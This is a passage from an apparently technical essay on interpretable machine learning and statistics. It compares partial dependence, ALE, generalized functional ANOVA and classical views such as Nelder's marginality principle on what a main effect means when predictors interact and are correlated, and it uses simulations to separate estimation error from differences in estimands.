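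The generalized functional ANOVA meets all six requirements where it is unique. A function that depends on only some of the predictors has a decomposition that uses only those predictors. Uniqueness rules out any other decomposition, so relevance and lean decomposability hold. Each term satisfies hierarchical orthogonality by itself, so decomposing it again leaves it unchanged. The terms average zero by definition, and they match PD when the predictors are independent. The generalized functional ANOVA is therefore a fourth acceptable method, in addition to the three that Iwasawa and Matsumori list, and it gives a fourth main effect for the product.

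### When is the decomposition unique?

The defence of the generalized functional ANOVA depends on its decomposition being unique. Chastaing and colleagues prove that the decomposition exists and is unique if, for every division of the predictors into two groups, the joint density never falls below some fixed fraction of the density the predictors would have if the two groups were independent. Correlated normal predictors violate this condition, because in the empty corners of the scatter plot the joint density becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of the density under independence.

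We don't need the theorem for the running example. The decomposition exists, since we have written it down, and a short argument shows that it is unique. If there were two, subtracting one from the other would give terms h1(x1), h2(x2) and h12(x1, x2) that add up to zero. Since h12 is uncorrelated with h1 and h2 but equals minus their sum, it must be zero. Then h1(x1) = −h2(x2) for every combination of values. Changing x1 while x2 stays fixed cannot change the right-hand side, so h1 is constant, and since it averages zero, it is zero. The same argument applies to h2.

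This argument fails only if x1 cannot change while x2 stays fixed. For instance, at ρ = 1, x2 always equals x1, so we can assign any part of x1² to either predictor. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves a decomposition result for any number of predictors under two conditions weaker than independence. One condition, non-perfect functional dependence, rules out cases where one predictor is a function of another.

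Two papers from 2026 make the decomposition explicit. Ferrere and colleagues treat continuous predictors on a bounded box, with a joint density that is bounded above and stays above some positive number. They build each interaction between x1 and x2 from products of Legendre polynomials, one in each predictor, divided by the joint density of x1 and x2. When we multiply such a building block by any function of x1 and average over the data, the density in the average cancels the density in the denominator. The remaining integral over x2 is of a Legendre polynomial, so it is zero unless that polynomial is constant. Hierarchical orthogonality therefore holds automatically, and the analyst only has to estimate the coefficients.

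This answers part of Apley and Zhu's complaint about computation, but the analyst still has to estimate densities. A density can also satisfy the lower limit and still be extremely small. If we cut off the running example at −3 and 3, it meets the conditions, but at ρ = 0.9 the density in the empty corners is below 10⁻³⁹. Dividing by it gives enormous values where there are no data.

In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for categorical predictors that also divides by probabilities. In the AND table with correlation 0.6, the interaction in each cell is 0.04 divided by the cell's probability, positive where the predictors are equal and negative where they differ. This gives 0.04/0.4 = 0.1 and −0.04/0.1 = −0.4, the same values as purification, but without repeated passes.

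If every combination of categories has a positive probability, the solution is unique. If some cells are empty, the formula has more building blocks than it needs, and different choices can give different decompositions. In Ferrere and colleagues' simplest example, two binary predictors are always equal, so one can attribute the whole function to either. They stress that this ambiguity is a property of the data and affects any decomposition of this kind.

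The main effects can be unique even when some cells are empty. In another example from the same paper, only the combination (1, 1) never occurs. An interaction that averages zero in every row and column must be zero here. The cell (1, 0) is alone in its row and (0, 1) is alone in its column, so the interaction is zero in both, and it must then be zero in (0, 0) too. On these data, OR equals x1 + x2 and has no interaction. With two predictors, the main effects are unique as long as you can get from any occurring combination to any other by changing one predictor at a time, without passing through an empty cell.

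In most categorical data sets, many combinations of predictor values never occur. Ferrere and colleagues analyse a mushroom data set whose 22 predictors allow about 10¹⁴ combinations, of which at most 8,124 occur. Main effects alone reproduce the model's output almost perfectly for the mushrooms, but they explain only 0.3% of the variance in a data set of poker hands. To choose among equally accurate decompositions, the algorithm adds main effects before interactions. This preference for simplicity is sensible, but it doesn't follow from hierarchical orthogonality.

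### The main effects side by side

For the product of two standard normal predictors, the rules give x1 the following main effects. The fourth column shows the interaction's variance as a percentage of the output's variance. This percentage can exceed 100% because in some decompositions the interaction cancels part of the main effects.

| Rule | Main effect of x1 | Value at x1 = 2, ρ = 0.9 | Variance of the interaction, ρ = 0.9 | Meets the six requirements? |
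|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0 | 100% | Yes, in the corrected version |
| ALE | ½ρ(x1² − 1) | 1.35 | 2.0% | Yes |
| Generalized functional ANOVA | ρ/(1 + ρ²) · (x1² − 1) | 1.49 | 1.1% | Yes, where it is unique |
| Conditional expectations, reference value 0 | ρ(x1² − 1) | 2.7 | 66% | Yes |
| Conditional expectations, reference value 1 | ρ(x1² − x1 − 1) | 0.9 | 236% | Yes |
| M plot (functional ANOVA with plain conditional expectations) | ρ(x1² − 1) | 2.7 | 66% | No, fails on additive functions |
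| Other predictor held at 1 | x1 | 2 | 310% | No, fails consistency with PD |

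## When do statisticians accept a main effect despite an interaction?

The splitting rules give x1 six different main effects in the product x1·x2. Statisticians argued about similar disagreements in field experiments and regression long before PD and ALE existed. Some hold that nobody should test a main effect while its interaction is in the model. Others routinely report main effects alongside interactions because they want to know an average effect.

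### A coefficient that depends on the origin

The usual regression with an interaction is

y = a + b·x1 + c·x2 + d·x1·x2

The slope of x1 in this formula is b + d·x2, so b is the slope of x1 only where x2 = 0. Suppose the analyst now measures x2 from a new origin m, writing x2 = m + z. Then

y = (a + c·m) + (b + d·m)·x1 + c·z + d·x1·z

The coefficient of x1 has changed from b to b + d·m, but the interaction coefficient d and every prediction are the same as before.

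For example, let y be the growth of a plant, x1 its weekly water in litres and x2 the temperature in degrees Celsius, with

y = 10 − x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.2x1x2

| Temperature scale | Coefficient of x1 | Slope of x1 at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees Celsius | −1 | 3 |
| Degrees Fahrenheit | −4.56 | 3 |
| Kelvin | −55.63 | 3 |
| Degrees Celsius above 20 | 3 | 3 |

Someone who looked only at the coefficient of x1 would think water harms the plant on three of these scales and helps it on the fourth. On the kelvin scale, this coefficient is the effect of water at absolute zero.

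Venables (2000), in *Exegeses on Linear Models*, regresses the hardness of 36 timber samples on their density and its square, which acts like an interaction of density with itself. The linear coefficient is 9.43 with a standard error of 14.94, so a routine test would suggest dropping the linear term. But this coefficient is the slope at a density of zero, and the lightest sample has a density of 24.7. When Venables measures density from its median, the linear coefficient becomes 51.99 with a standard error of 2.63, while the coefficient of the square stays at 0.51.

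### What mean-centring fixes

Mean-centring is subtracting each predictor's mean before forming the product. The coefficient b is then the slope of x1 at the average x2. In this regression, this slope is also the average partial derivative and the slope of the PD line. Centring therefore replaces a slope at an arbitrary point with one that describes the data on average.

Software that standardises predictors must undo this to report results in the original units. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (Echarghaoui and Tibshirani, 2026) uses a conversion formula that changes each main-effect coefficient by an amount proportional to the interaction coefficient and the other predictor's mean. In Grömping's model, the conversion changes the coefficient of x2 from 0.5 per unit back to −0.5.

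Centring doesn't change d or the predictions, and the slope of x1 still differs from case to case. Like the PD slope, b depends on the population's average x2.

Centring also doesn't make dependent predictors independent. In the running example, both predictors already have mean zero, and b is zero. For jointly normal predictors, the centred product is uncorrelated with x1 and with x2, whatever their correlation ρ, so a straight-line main effect captures none of it. But the correlation between x1·x2 and x1² is √2·ρ/√(1 + ρ²), which is 0.95 at ρ = 0.9, so curved main effects can capture part of the interaction even after centring. Venables warns that complicated main-effect models can sometimes imitate simple interactions fairly well, but predict poorly and can mislead people who interpret them.

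### The marginality principle

The best-known objection to main effects under interaction comes from Nelder (1977), in *A Reformulation of Linear Models*. A table of average responses for two factors, A and B (predictors with a few fixed levels), has a row for each level of A and a column for each level of B. An unrestricted term for the combinations of A and B can reproduce any pattern in this table, including one in which only the rows differ. The term therefore already contains the main effect of A, which Nelder calls "marginal" to the interaction. If a program fits this term first, nothing remains for A to explain. The program can report a separate contribution from A only by constraining the interaction, for example by making it sum to zero in every row and column.

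Under the marginality principle, which follows from this, an analyst who keeps an interaction in a model also keeps its main effects, without testing whether they are zero. Nelder considered models with an interaction but no main effects to be "of no practical interest". *Variable selection in linear mixed model meta-regression with suspected interaction effects* (Igelmann, Lorenz and Pauly, 2026) still follows the principle and gives a formula for the number of models it allows. With two predictors, there are eight ways to include or omit x1, x2 and x1·x2, and five are allowed. The other three include the product but omit at least one main effect. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani call the requirement to include both main effects strong hierarchy, and the looser requirement to include at least one weak hierarchy.

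Venables argues that if a change of units makes no difference to the problem, it should make no difference to the choice of model. A model with x1·x2 but no x1 fails this test, because moving the origin of x2 brings x1 back. The argument is weaker when zero has a physical meaning. For example, the area of a rectangle is its length times its width, so a model of area needs no separate term for length. Venables accepts such exceptions, calling marginality "not a totally rigid principle", but considers them extremely rare.

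Venables mainly criticizes the "Type III" sum of squares, which the statistical package SAS made popular. It measures how much of the variation in the response a main effect explains after accounting for all the other terms, including the effect's own interactions. He argues that when there is an interaction, an ordinary test of a main effect depends on how many cases are in each cell of the table. The Type III test removes this dependence by using a fixed hypothesis, but he calls that hypothesis equally arbitrary.

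The choice of test can change the conclusion about a main effect. In the published discussion of Nelder's paper, Aitkin described a survey that classified people by sex and by five religious groups, with unequal numbers in the cells. When the analysis adjusted sex for religion and for their interaction, the sum of squares for sex was 11.17, which was not significant at the 2.5% level. The interaction was not significant either, and when it was removed, the sum of squares for sex rose to 28.71, which was significant well beyond the 1% level. An analyst who relied on the first test would have dropped a predictor that mattered. In a balanced experiment, removing the interaction would not have changed the sum of squares for sex.

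The marginality principle is about which terms belong in a model and which tests to run. It requires main effects to stay in the model and does not imply that they are meaningless. In his reply to the discussion, Nelder distinguished fitting a model from later using it to answer questions, and said that his paper covered only the fitting. Venables goes further when he writes that under interaction it is "difficult to see" why main effects can be of any interest, but one can accept marginality without accepting that claim.

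### Interactions without main effects

Several statisticians at the reading of Nelder's paper gave examples of interactions without main effects. Cox described cutting equal strips of paper into ten pieces by eye and weighing the pieces. The strips all weigh the same, so there is no main effect of strip, but the pieces vary in weight. Preece pointed out that an experimenter working near the peak of a response may find large interactions and almost no main effects. Near-zero main effects are then useful evidence that the peak is close.

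Lindley's objection was more general. In his example, two factors each have levels 0 and 1, and the yield is 3 when the second factor is 0 and 5 when it is 1, regardless of the first. He keeps the first factor but replaces the second with a new one that is 0 when the original two are equal and 1 when they differ. The yield is now 3 when the first factor and the new one are equal and 5 when they differ, which is a pure interaction, although the experiment and the yields are the same. Nelder agreed that such recoding is possible but replied that, like a rotation of axes, it may make no practical sense.

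The running example can be recoded in the opposite direction. With the sum s = x1 + x2 and the difference t = x1 − x2,

x1·x2 = ¼s² − ¼t²

For two normal predictors with equal variances, s and t are independent, so the product is an additive function of two independent predictors, and PD gives the same main effects as ALE. At ρ = 0.9, the sum alone accounts for 99.7% of the output's variance. The additive form describes the function exactly, but it doesn't give the effect of x1, because changing x1 while x2 stays fixed changes both s and t.

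### Averages over stated levels

Tukey, who also took part in the discussion, rejected a general ban on testing main effects under interaction. He imagined a manufacturer choosing between two flavours of a sweet. Even if men and women have very different preferences, the manufacturer wants to know which flavour will sell better in total. Frane and Jennrich gave a similar example with two laboratories that must buy the same chemical analyser. Suppose the first analyser costs 100 a day to run in one laboratory and 140 in the other, while the second costs 130 and 100 respectively. The totals are 240 and 230, so they should buy the second, although it costs more in the first laboratory. If each laboratory could choose its own analyser, the total would be 200 and the main effect would be the wrong basis for the choice.

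Experimenters have used averages of this kind since the 1930s. In a factorial experiment they try every combination of the factors' levels. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, report that Yates defined the main effect of a factor A in 1935 as

½ · [(effect of A without B) + (effect of A with B)]

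The main effect of A is the average of A's effects at the two levels of B, and the interaction is half the difference between those effects. The main effect has a definite meaning however large the interaction is, because its definition specifies the levels of B and weights them equally.

Walwyn and colleagues recount that Fisher saw an advantage in averaging because a result that holds while other conditions vary has a wider basis than one from a single set of conditions. Neyman objected in 1935 that experimenters want the separate effects, which may be quite different from the average and which small experiments estimate poorly. Yates answered that nobody had claimed the separate effects were the same as the average. Two years later he wrote that experimenters who study one factor and guess the best levels of the others are "merely emulating the tactics of an ostrich".

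Medical researchers later took up factorial designs for a different purpose. In 1978 Peto recommended them for testing two unrelated treatments with the resources needed to test one. Researchers running such a trial usually want the effect of each drug when given alone, and they include the patients who receive both drugs to make the estimate more precise. Brittain and Wittes pointed out in 1989 that an interaction biases this estimate, and in 2013 Kahan recommended analysing the four groups separately. Walwyn and colleagues argue that the bias comes from using a drug's average effect to estimate its effect when given alone. The bias does not arise when researchers want the average effect itself.

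A main effect that gives equal weight to the effects of A with and without B needs a justification. Brittain and Wittes consider the main effect useful when the treatments in the trial reflect the range found in medical practice. Kahan and colleagues list another target, the effect of A when patients receive B as they normally would. If one patient in ten normally takes B, the effect of A with B gets a weight of 0.1 in that average, instead of 0.5.

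### Interactions that reverse the sign

The weights matter most when a predictor helps in some cases and harms in others. Walwyn and colleagues give an example from a trial of text messages for smokers who wanted to quit. One set of messages was meant to improve their capability to quit, and another was meant to improve their opportunity to quit. The table shows the share who reported a month later that they were not smoking.

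| | No capability messages | Capability messages |
|---|---|---|
| **No opportunity messages** | 41% | 43% |
| **Opportunity messages** | 43% | 31% |

Capability messages raised the share by 2 percentage points when sent alone and lowered it by 12 when smokers also received the opportunity messages. The main effect is −5 points, which describes neither group. If a fraction w of smokers receives opportunity messages, the average effect of capability messages is 2 − 14w points, which is positive when w is below 1/7 and negative when w is above 1/7.

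The reversal is uncertain. In the logistic regression, the interaction has a p-value of 0.019, which is fair evidence that the two effects differ. But the positive effect estimated for capability messages sent alone has a p-value of 0.65, so the trial is poor evidence that this effect is positive.

When an interaction changes the size of an effect but never its direction, the average effect has that same direction whatever weights are used. This also holds for PD and ALE, since the slope of each curve at a given x1 is an average of local effects. If the local effect of x1 is positive at that x1 for every value of x2, both curves rise there, however strongly the predictors depend on each other.

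In the running example, by contrast, the local effect is negative for half of all cases. If X2 had mean 3 instead, the local effect would be positive for 99.9% of cases. At ρ = 0.9, the ALE curve would slope upward for all but about four cases in 10,000, and the PD line would slope upward everywhere. The ALE curve would still bend while the PD line stayed straight, but an analyst could safely report that the output rises with x1.

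Reversals also persist under changes of scale that remove other interactions. Igelmann and colleagues mention that the distinction between main effects and interactions can depend on the scale of measurement. For instance, if x1 and x2 are both positive, taking the log of x1·x2 removes the interaction, because log(x1·x2) = log x1 + log x2. No increasing transformation of the output can remove a reversal, because it preserves the direction of every change. Moving the origin of x2 doesn't remove it either, since the local effect in each case stays the same. A reversal is therefore a better warning sign than the size of b or d.

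### Setting a predictor for everyone

In causal inference, an average effect is well defined even if individual effects differ, as long as one names the population and the intervention. The average treatment effect is the mean outcome if everyone received a treatment, minus the mean outcome if nobody did. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that Friedman's formula for PD is the same as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard formula for such effects:

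E[Y if x1 is set to v for everyone] = average over X2 of E[Y | X1 = v, X2]

The right-hand side is the PD curve at v if the model f correctly gives the mean response. The left-hand side equals it only if x1 also has no effect on the other predictors. Those predictors must also block every "back-door path", meaning that they account for all common causes of x1 and the response. Zhao and Hastie call this a fairly strong requirement. *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) adds that nobody can verify or refute the back-door condition from observational data alone.

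Zhao and Hastie use partial dependence (PD) curves to study air pollution and house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution does not cause the other predictors, such as crime and distance to the city centre. The curves from three models are roughly flat until pollution reaches about 0.67 on their scale, where prices drop. They leave open whether pollution causes the drop or whether it comes from a common cause missing from the data.

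In the running example, suppose x1 is the dose of a drug, x2 is the severity of an illness before treatment, and the mean outcome is x1·x2, all in standard units. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, which produces the correlation of 0.9. If both conditions hold, PD's zero is correct as a causal result, because the mean outcome is the same whichever single dose everyone receives. But the dose still matters, since the mean outcome is E[X1·X2] = 0.9 under the doctors' present choices and would fall to 0 if they gave every patient the same dose.

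Now suppose x1 affects x2, with X2 = 0.9X1 plus independent noise. The data would look identical, but setting x1 to 2 for everyone would also raise the average x2 to 1.8, and the mean outcome would be 3.6. The M plot shows this total effect. PD still has a causal meaning, but a narrower one. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that PD shows natural direct effects, in which x1 changes while the other predictors keep the values they had before the intervention.

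In *Causal Perspectives*, a discussion of Apley and Zhu's paper, Zhao (2024) distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the world. An analyst can change x1 in a model's input without changing x2, so the assumption about common causes holds automatically for the model's output but may fail for the real response.

Zhao also gives an example that amounts to Lindley's recoding. The output is X2, a random sign of +1 or −1, and X1 is an independent random sign. Changing X1 has no effect if X2 stays fixed, but it reverses the output if X2 is the product of X1 and a third random sign that stays fixed. The data on X1 and the output are the same in both cases, so choosing between the descriptions requires knowing what stays fixed when X1 changes. We can then make Nelder's "practical sense" more definite by saying that a useful coding matches the changes people can make.

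### Shifting a predictor slightly

Predicting the effect of giving everyone the same dose requires data, or trust in the model, for combinations of dose and severity that may never occur. At ρ = 0.9, patients with a severity of 1.8 receive an average dose of 1.62, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A dose of −2 would be more than eight standard deviations below that average. Raising these patients' doses by 0.1 would move them by less than a quarter of a standard deviation.

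Rothenhäusler and Yu (2019), in *Incremental Causal Effects*, study small shifts of this kind. They define the effect as the change in the mean outcome when everyone's treatment increases slightly from its present level, divided by the size of the increase. They show that data can identify this effect under weaker assumptions than the effect of giving everyone the same dose. Patients with the same measured characteristics must be able to receive slightly different doses, but not necessarily every possible dose. Hidden differences between patients are allowed if, near each dose, they are unrelated either to the dose or to the expected outcome. For instance, a doctor may treat two groups of patients very differently, as long as patients with similar doses are comparable.

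Rothenhäusler and Yu's result holds separately for patients with a given dose and given characteristics, for whom the causal slope equals the slope of the mean response. Averaging it over all patients with the same dose gives the slope of the ALE curve at that dose. In the drug example, the different interventions have these effects:

| Intervention at ρ = 0.9 | Change in mean outcome | Method |
|---|---|---|
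| Give everyone dose 2 instead of dose 0 | 0 | PD |
| Raise every patient's dose by 0.1 | 0 | Average partial derivative |
| Raise doses by 0.1 for patients near dose 1 | +0.09 in that group | ALE slope |
| Raise doses by 0.1 for patients near dose −1 | −0.09 in that group | ALE slope |

Small shifts can also be easier to estimate. Rothenhäusler and Yu compare the error of a small-shift estimate with the error in estimating the difference between giving everyone one dose and giving everyone another. In large samples, the small-shift estimate is at least as precise per unit of dose if the regression is flexible enough and doses are normally distributed with constant variance given the other predictors, as in the running example.

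The drawback is that a small shift may not be the change anyone plans to make. *Optimally weighted average derivative effects* (2023) notes that it may be unclear which shift to study, and that a large one may be unrealistic for some cases. We can't infer the effect of doubling doses from the effect per unit at current doses. A treatment that patients either receive or don't can't be shifted slightly. For such treatments, the review *Incremental causal effects* (2021) describes multiplying each person's odds of treatment by a chosen factor. The resulting effect is well defined even if some people are certain to be treated or certain not to be.

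### Which defences survive dependence?

In a factorial experiment with equal numbers in every cell, the factors are independent, so the average effect of A is the same over everyone, over those who received A and over those who did not. Dependence can make these averages differ. Take again the logical AND of two binary predictors with correlation 0.6, where x2 is 1 for 80% of cases with x1 = 1 and 20% of cases with x1 = 0. Changing x1 from 0 to 1 has an effect of 1 if x2 = 1 and 0 otherwise. The average effect is 0.5 over all cases, 0.2 over cases with x1 = 0, and 0.8 over cases with x1 = 1. If x1 is participation in a social programme, 0.2 is the average benefit of extending the programme to people outside it, and 0.8 is the average loss to current participants if it ends. Zhao's version of ALE for a binary predictor gives 0.2, while PD gives 0.5.

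Yates's average therefore remains meaningful when predictors depend on each other, but the analyst has to state the weights because "the main effect" no longer identifies it. The model also has to be right for combinations of predictor values that may be rare. The same applies to the centred coefficient, which is a correct average over all cases but can be far from the average at a particular x1. The marginality principle still applies, since it concerns the model's terms, but it doesn't help in choosing weights.

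The argument from direction is stronger. If the local effect of x1 has the same sign in every case, ALE shows that direction at any correlation, and PD does too if the sign also stays the same for combinations of predictor values that don't occur. The argument doesn't apply to x1·x2 with zero means, where the sign reverses in half of the cases.

Both main effects can be defended causally, but only for specific interventions. PD correctly gives zero as the difference between setting x1 to one value for every case and setting it to another, if x1 does not affect x2, there are no hidden common causes, and the function is accurate in the empty corners of the scatter plot. The ALE slope correctly gives the effect of a small shift in x1 among cases near a given value, and needs no data from those corners. This justifies each slope of the ALE parabola separately, but not the difference in height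 between distant points.

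## How much of the disagreement in fitted models is estimation error?

The causal defence of PD requires a function that is accurate in the empty corners of the scatter plot. The formula x1·x2 is accurate there by definition, so in the running example PD and ALE can differ only because they have different estimands. With a fitted model, they can also differ because the model is wrong at combinations of predictor values that PD uses and ALE avoids.

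Let f be the true function and f̂ the model fitted to data. Then

PD of f̂ − ALE of f̂ = (PD of f − ALE of f) + (error of PD) − (error of ALE)

where each error is a method's curve for f̂ minus its curve for f. The first bracket is the difference between the estimands. If f is additive this bracket is zero, and any gap between the two curves is estimation error.

The curves would also agree if f̂ were additive, even if it estimated the true function poorly. A gap between them therefore shows that f̂ contains an interaction, which the true function may or may not have.

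### Apley and Zhu's simulations

Apley and Zhu argued against PD using an example whose true function is additive, x1 + x2². They spread 200 cases evenly along a segment of the line x2 = x1 and added normal noise with standard deviation 0.05 to both predictors. If the segment runs from 0 to 1, the predictors' correlation is about 0.97. The response had no noise, and a regression tree with about 100 leaves did best in cross-validation.

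The ALE curves for this tree came close to the true line and the true parabola. The PD curve for x1 was much too high at small x1, and the PD curve for x2 was too low at small x2. The PD errors came from the two empty corners. At x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.8, for example, the true output is 0.84. A tree that has split on x2 alone predicts the average output of cases with x2 near 0.8, which is about 1.44 because their x1 is also near 0.8. At x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.2, the true output is again 0.84, but such a tree predicts about 0.24.

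In the second simulation, Apley and Zhu added noise to the response, replaced the tree with a small neural network, and repeated the exercise on 50 new data sets. In cross-validation, the networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variance, about as much as the noise allows (97.2%). The ALE curves were close to the truth in all 50 repetitions. Many of the PD curves were so far off that Apley and Zhu considered them of little use, and an analyst could not have detected this from the networks' accuracy on the data.

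Zhu and Apley later extended the argument to variable importance scores. When predictors are highly correlated, common versions of these scores also rely on predictions far outside the data. Versions that stay near the data can understate the importance of correlated predictors.

The simulations show that extrapolation alone can ruin a PD curve, but not that ALE is reliable. If the tree had split only on x2, its predictions would not depend on x1, and PD and ALE would both wrongly show that x1 has no effect. ALE can recover the effect of x1 only if the model has learned it from the narrow scatter of cases around the line.

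*Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models* (Chang and Chang, 2025) treats PD and ALE as one procedure with different evaluation points. ALE's points always lie within one bin width of a real case, but quantile bins are wide at the ends of the range, so points there can still be far from the data. With 2,000 cases of a standard normal predictor and 40 bins, the last bin runs from 1.96 to the largest value, typically about 3.4. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, ALE would move a case with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.8 to x1 = 3.4, about four standard deviations above the usual x1 for that x2.

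ALE also needs accurate slopes, which are harder to get than accurate outputs. If two predictions are each wrong by up to 0.01 and the step between them is 0.02, the slope can be wrong by as much as 1. Chang and Chang therefore assume that the model's error shrinks faster than the step when they prove that their own estimator converges to ALE's estimand. Their estimator replaces ALE's two points per case with the corners of a small cube around the case. In their simulations it was more accurate than ALE, especially at high correlations. Because the estimand is the same, the improvement comes entirely from lower estimation error.

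### Feeling temperature and bicycle rentals

Apley and Zhu's bicycle model is a real example of a large gap between ALE and PD curves. Its predictors include air temperature, humidity, wind speed and "feeling" temperature. The ALE curve for feeling temperature rises until about 26 °C and then falls, while the PD curve for the same network keeps rising, even beyond 40 °C. Apley and Zhu attribute the difference to extrapolation and prefer the ALE curve because it agrees much better with common sense.

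Common sense can't settle this. The main effect of feeling temperature is what it contributes beyond air temperature, humidity and wind speed. Feeling temperature depends largely on those three, so it can vary little on its own, and few people have any intuition about how that variation affects rentals. Most people would expect fewer rentals in extreme heat, but air temperature is also high on such days. Their expectation is about all the weather predictors moving together, which is closer to what an M plot shows.

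A perfect model could also produce this pattern. Suppose a higher feeling temperature attracts riders in January and deters them in July. Because feeling temperature and month vary together, the average local effect would be positive at low temperatures and negative at high ones, so the ALE curve would rise and then fall. PD averages over all months at every temperature, so its curve could rise throughout if the gains in riders outweighed the losses over the year. The two plots prove that the network contains an interaction, but that interaction could be real or the result of bad extrapolation.

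### Random forests fitted to a function with an interaction

Grömping ran a simulation in which both reasons operate and the truth is available for comparison. She drew 2,000 cases from her linear model with the product term, added noise to the response, and fitted two linear regressions and two random forests. In one forest, each split uses a single predictor that the algorithm picks at random. In the other, each split uses whichever of the two predictors works better. She then compared each model with the true function over a grid that covers the whole rectangle of predictor values. These are her results at correlation −0.9:

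| Model | Variance explained in the data | Mean squared error on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with the product | 96.2% | 0.044 |
| Linear regression without the product | 94.4% | 29 |
| Forest, better predictor at each split | 95.3% | 133 |
| Forest, random predictor at each split | 95.3% | 336 |

A mean squared error of 336 corresponds to a typical error of 18, while the true function has a standard deviation of about 10 across the cases. The two forests are equally accurate on the data, and both beat the regression without the product, but on the grid they are far less accurate than that regression. The grid overstates the problem for PD, because it gives the most remote corners as much weight as the centre, while the PD curve for x2 weights each x1 value by how common it is. With uncorrelated predictors, the forests still had grid errors of 32 and 84, but their PD and ALE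 curves matched the targets quite well.

At correlation −0.9, neither method recovered its estimand. Cases with a high x2 have a low x1, and x1 has the stronger effect, so their output tends to be low. Splits on x2 therefore partly associate a high x2 with a low output, and there are no data in the empty corners to correct this. In the random-predictor forest, the ICE curves for x2 rise slightly where the actual cases lie and fall elsewhere. At every value of x2, more curves fall than rise, so their average, the PD curve, is almost flat, although its estimand rises by 0.5 per unit.

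The ALE curve adds up only the rising stretches near the data, and in the centre it rises about as steeply as its estimand. Further out it falls slightly, although the estimand keeps rising until x2 is about 64. Grömping suspects those regions had too few cases.

The true PD and ALE curves rise by the same amount between x2 = 40 and x2 = 60. If the estimated PD curve is nearly flat there and the estimated ALE curve rises, the difference is estimation error, nearly all of it in PD.

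Estimation error can also hide a difference between estimands. At correlation +0.9, the PD and ALE curves of the random-predictor forest were similar, and both lay between the two targets. The choice of method still mattered for the true function, so an analyst would have been wrong to conclude otherwise from the similar curves.

A tree that picks its predictor at random can still model an interaction, because it can split on x1 first and on x2 further down. Grömping is therefore wrong to write that the individual trees in the random-predictor forest cannot model one, which was her reason for expecting the forest to miss the interaction. The gap between PD and ALE at correlation −0.9 confirms that this forest has one.

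### Four parts of the error

Heiß and colleagues, in their analysis of error sources, split the expected squared error of a curve at a given x1 as follows:

mean squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

The model terms come from the fitted model, and the estimation terms come from using a finite set of cases to draw its curve. The two methods are exposed to them differently:

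| Part | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Model bias | The model's systematic error, averaged over all values of x2 | Systematic error in the model's changes across bins, averaged over the cases in each bin |
| Estimation bias | None if the cases are new to the model | Comes from wide bins and empty bins |
| Model variance | Depends on how much predictions vary between fits, at all values of x2 | Depends on how much the changes across bins vary between fits |
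| Estimation variance | Falls in proportion to the number of cases | Falls with the number of cases per bin |

Extrapolation is a problem in the first and third rows, where PD's averages include the empty corners. After centring, the curves' estimation variance comes only from interactions that involve x1, apart from some variation in how cases fall into ALE's bins.

One of their simulations is almost the running example. The true function is x1 + ½x2² + x1·x2, with standard normal predictors of correlation 0.9 and two further predictors that have no effect. The true PD curve for x1 is the line x1, and the true ALE curve is x1 + 0.45(x1² − 1). Heiß and colleagues fitted two kinds of model 30 times each. One was a generalized additive model (GAM), a sum of smooth curves, to which they added smooth surfaces for pairs of predictors. The other was XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees.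 They drew the curves either from all 1,250 training cases or from 250 held-out cases after training on the other 1,000. For carefully tuned models, the mean squared errors for x1 were:

| Model | Cases used for the curve | PD | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | Training | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| GAM | Held-out | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| XGBoost | Training | 0.281 | 0.016 |
| XGBoost | Held-out | 0.301 | 0.047 |

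We can compare these errors with the difference between the estimands. The mean square of 0.45(x1² − 1) is 0.41 over the whole distribution, or about 0.24 without the outermost 1% at each end, which is closer to the range that Heiß and colleagues plotted. For the GAM, then, PD's error is a few per cent of the difference between the estimands at most, and nearly all the disagreement between PD and ALE is about what a main effect is. For XGBoost, PD's error is about as large as that difference. (The GAM has an advantage here, because smooth surfaces for pairs of predictors can represent this true function.)

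About 96% of XGBoost's PD error on held-out cases was squared bias. This error fell only slowly with more data. With 10,000 cases in total, it was still 0.18, while the ALE error had fallen to 0.005. A GAM that Heiß and colleagues deliberately allowed to overfit had a similar PD error at that size, 0.22, but nearly all of it was variance. Its fits differed from one another away from the data, much like Apley and Zhu's neural networks, and its ALE error was only 0.002.

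### Training data or held-out data?

Some analysts prefer to draw the curves from held-out cases because the model may have overfitted its training data, while others prefer the training cases because there are more of them. In simulations by Heiß and colleagues, reusing the training data added no noticeable bias, even for overfitted models, and the larger number of cases usually made the curves more accurate. They therefore consider training data safe and often preferable, although they tested only low-dimensional problems and two kinds of model.

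The number of cases matters most for ALE. On the 250 held-out cases, the estimation variance for tuned XGBoost was 0.0004 for PD and 0.014 for ALE. The ALE curves had about 100 intervals, so each interval contained only two or three cases. For an overfitted XGBoost model, the total variance of the ALE curve was 0.10 when computed on the training cases and 0.53 when computed on the held-out cases.

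Heiß and colleagues also computed curves from exact functions, using samples of ten to a million cases. For predictors in an interaction, PD's squared error fell roughly as 1/n with n cases. With K bins, ALE's squared error was closer to K/n in small samples and approached 1/n in large ones. A smooth function changes less across a narrower bin, which offsets having fewer cases in the bin. A jump in a tree model stays the same size however narrow the bin is, so fine bins are riskier for trees.

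A third option is cross-validation. Heiß and colleagues fitted five models, computed each one's curve on the fifth of the data left out of its training, and averaged the five curves. This often reduced the variance, most clearly for overfitted models. Averaging can't remove a bias that all five models share, and the PD error of tuned XGBoost hardly changed (0.295).

### Describing the model or the truth

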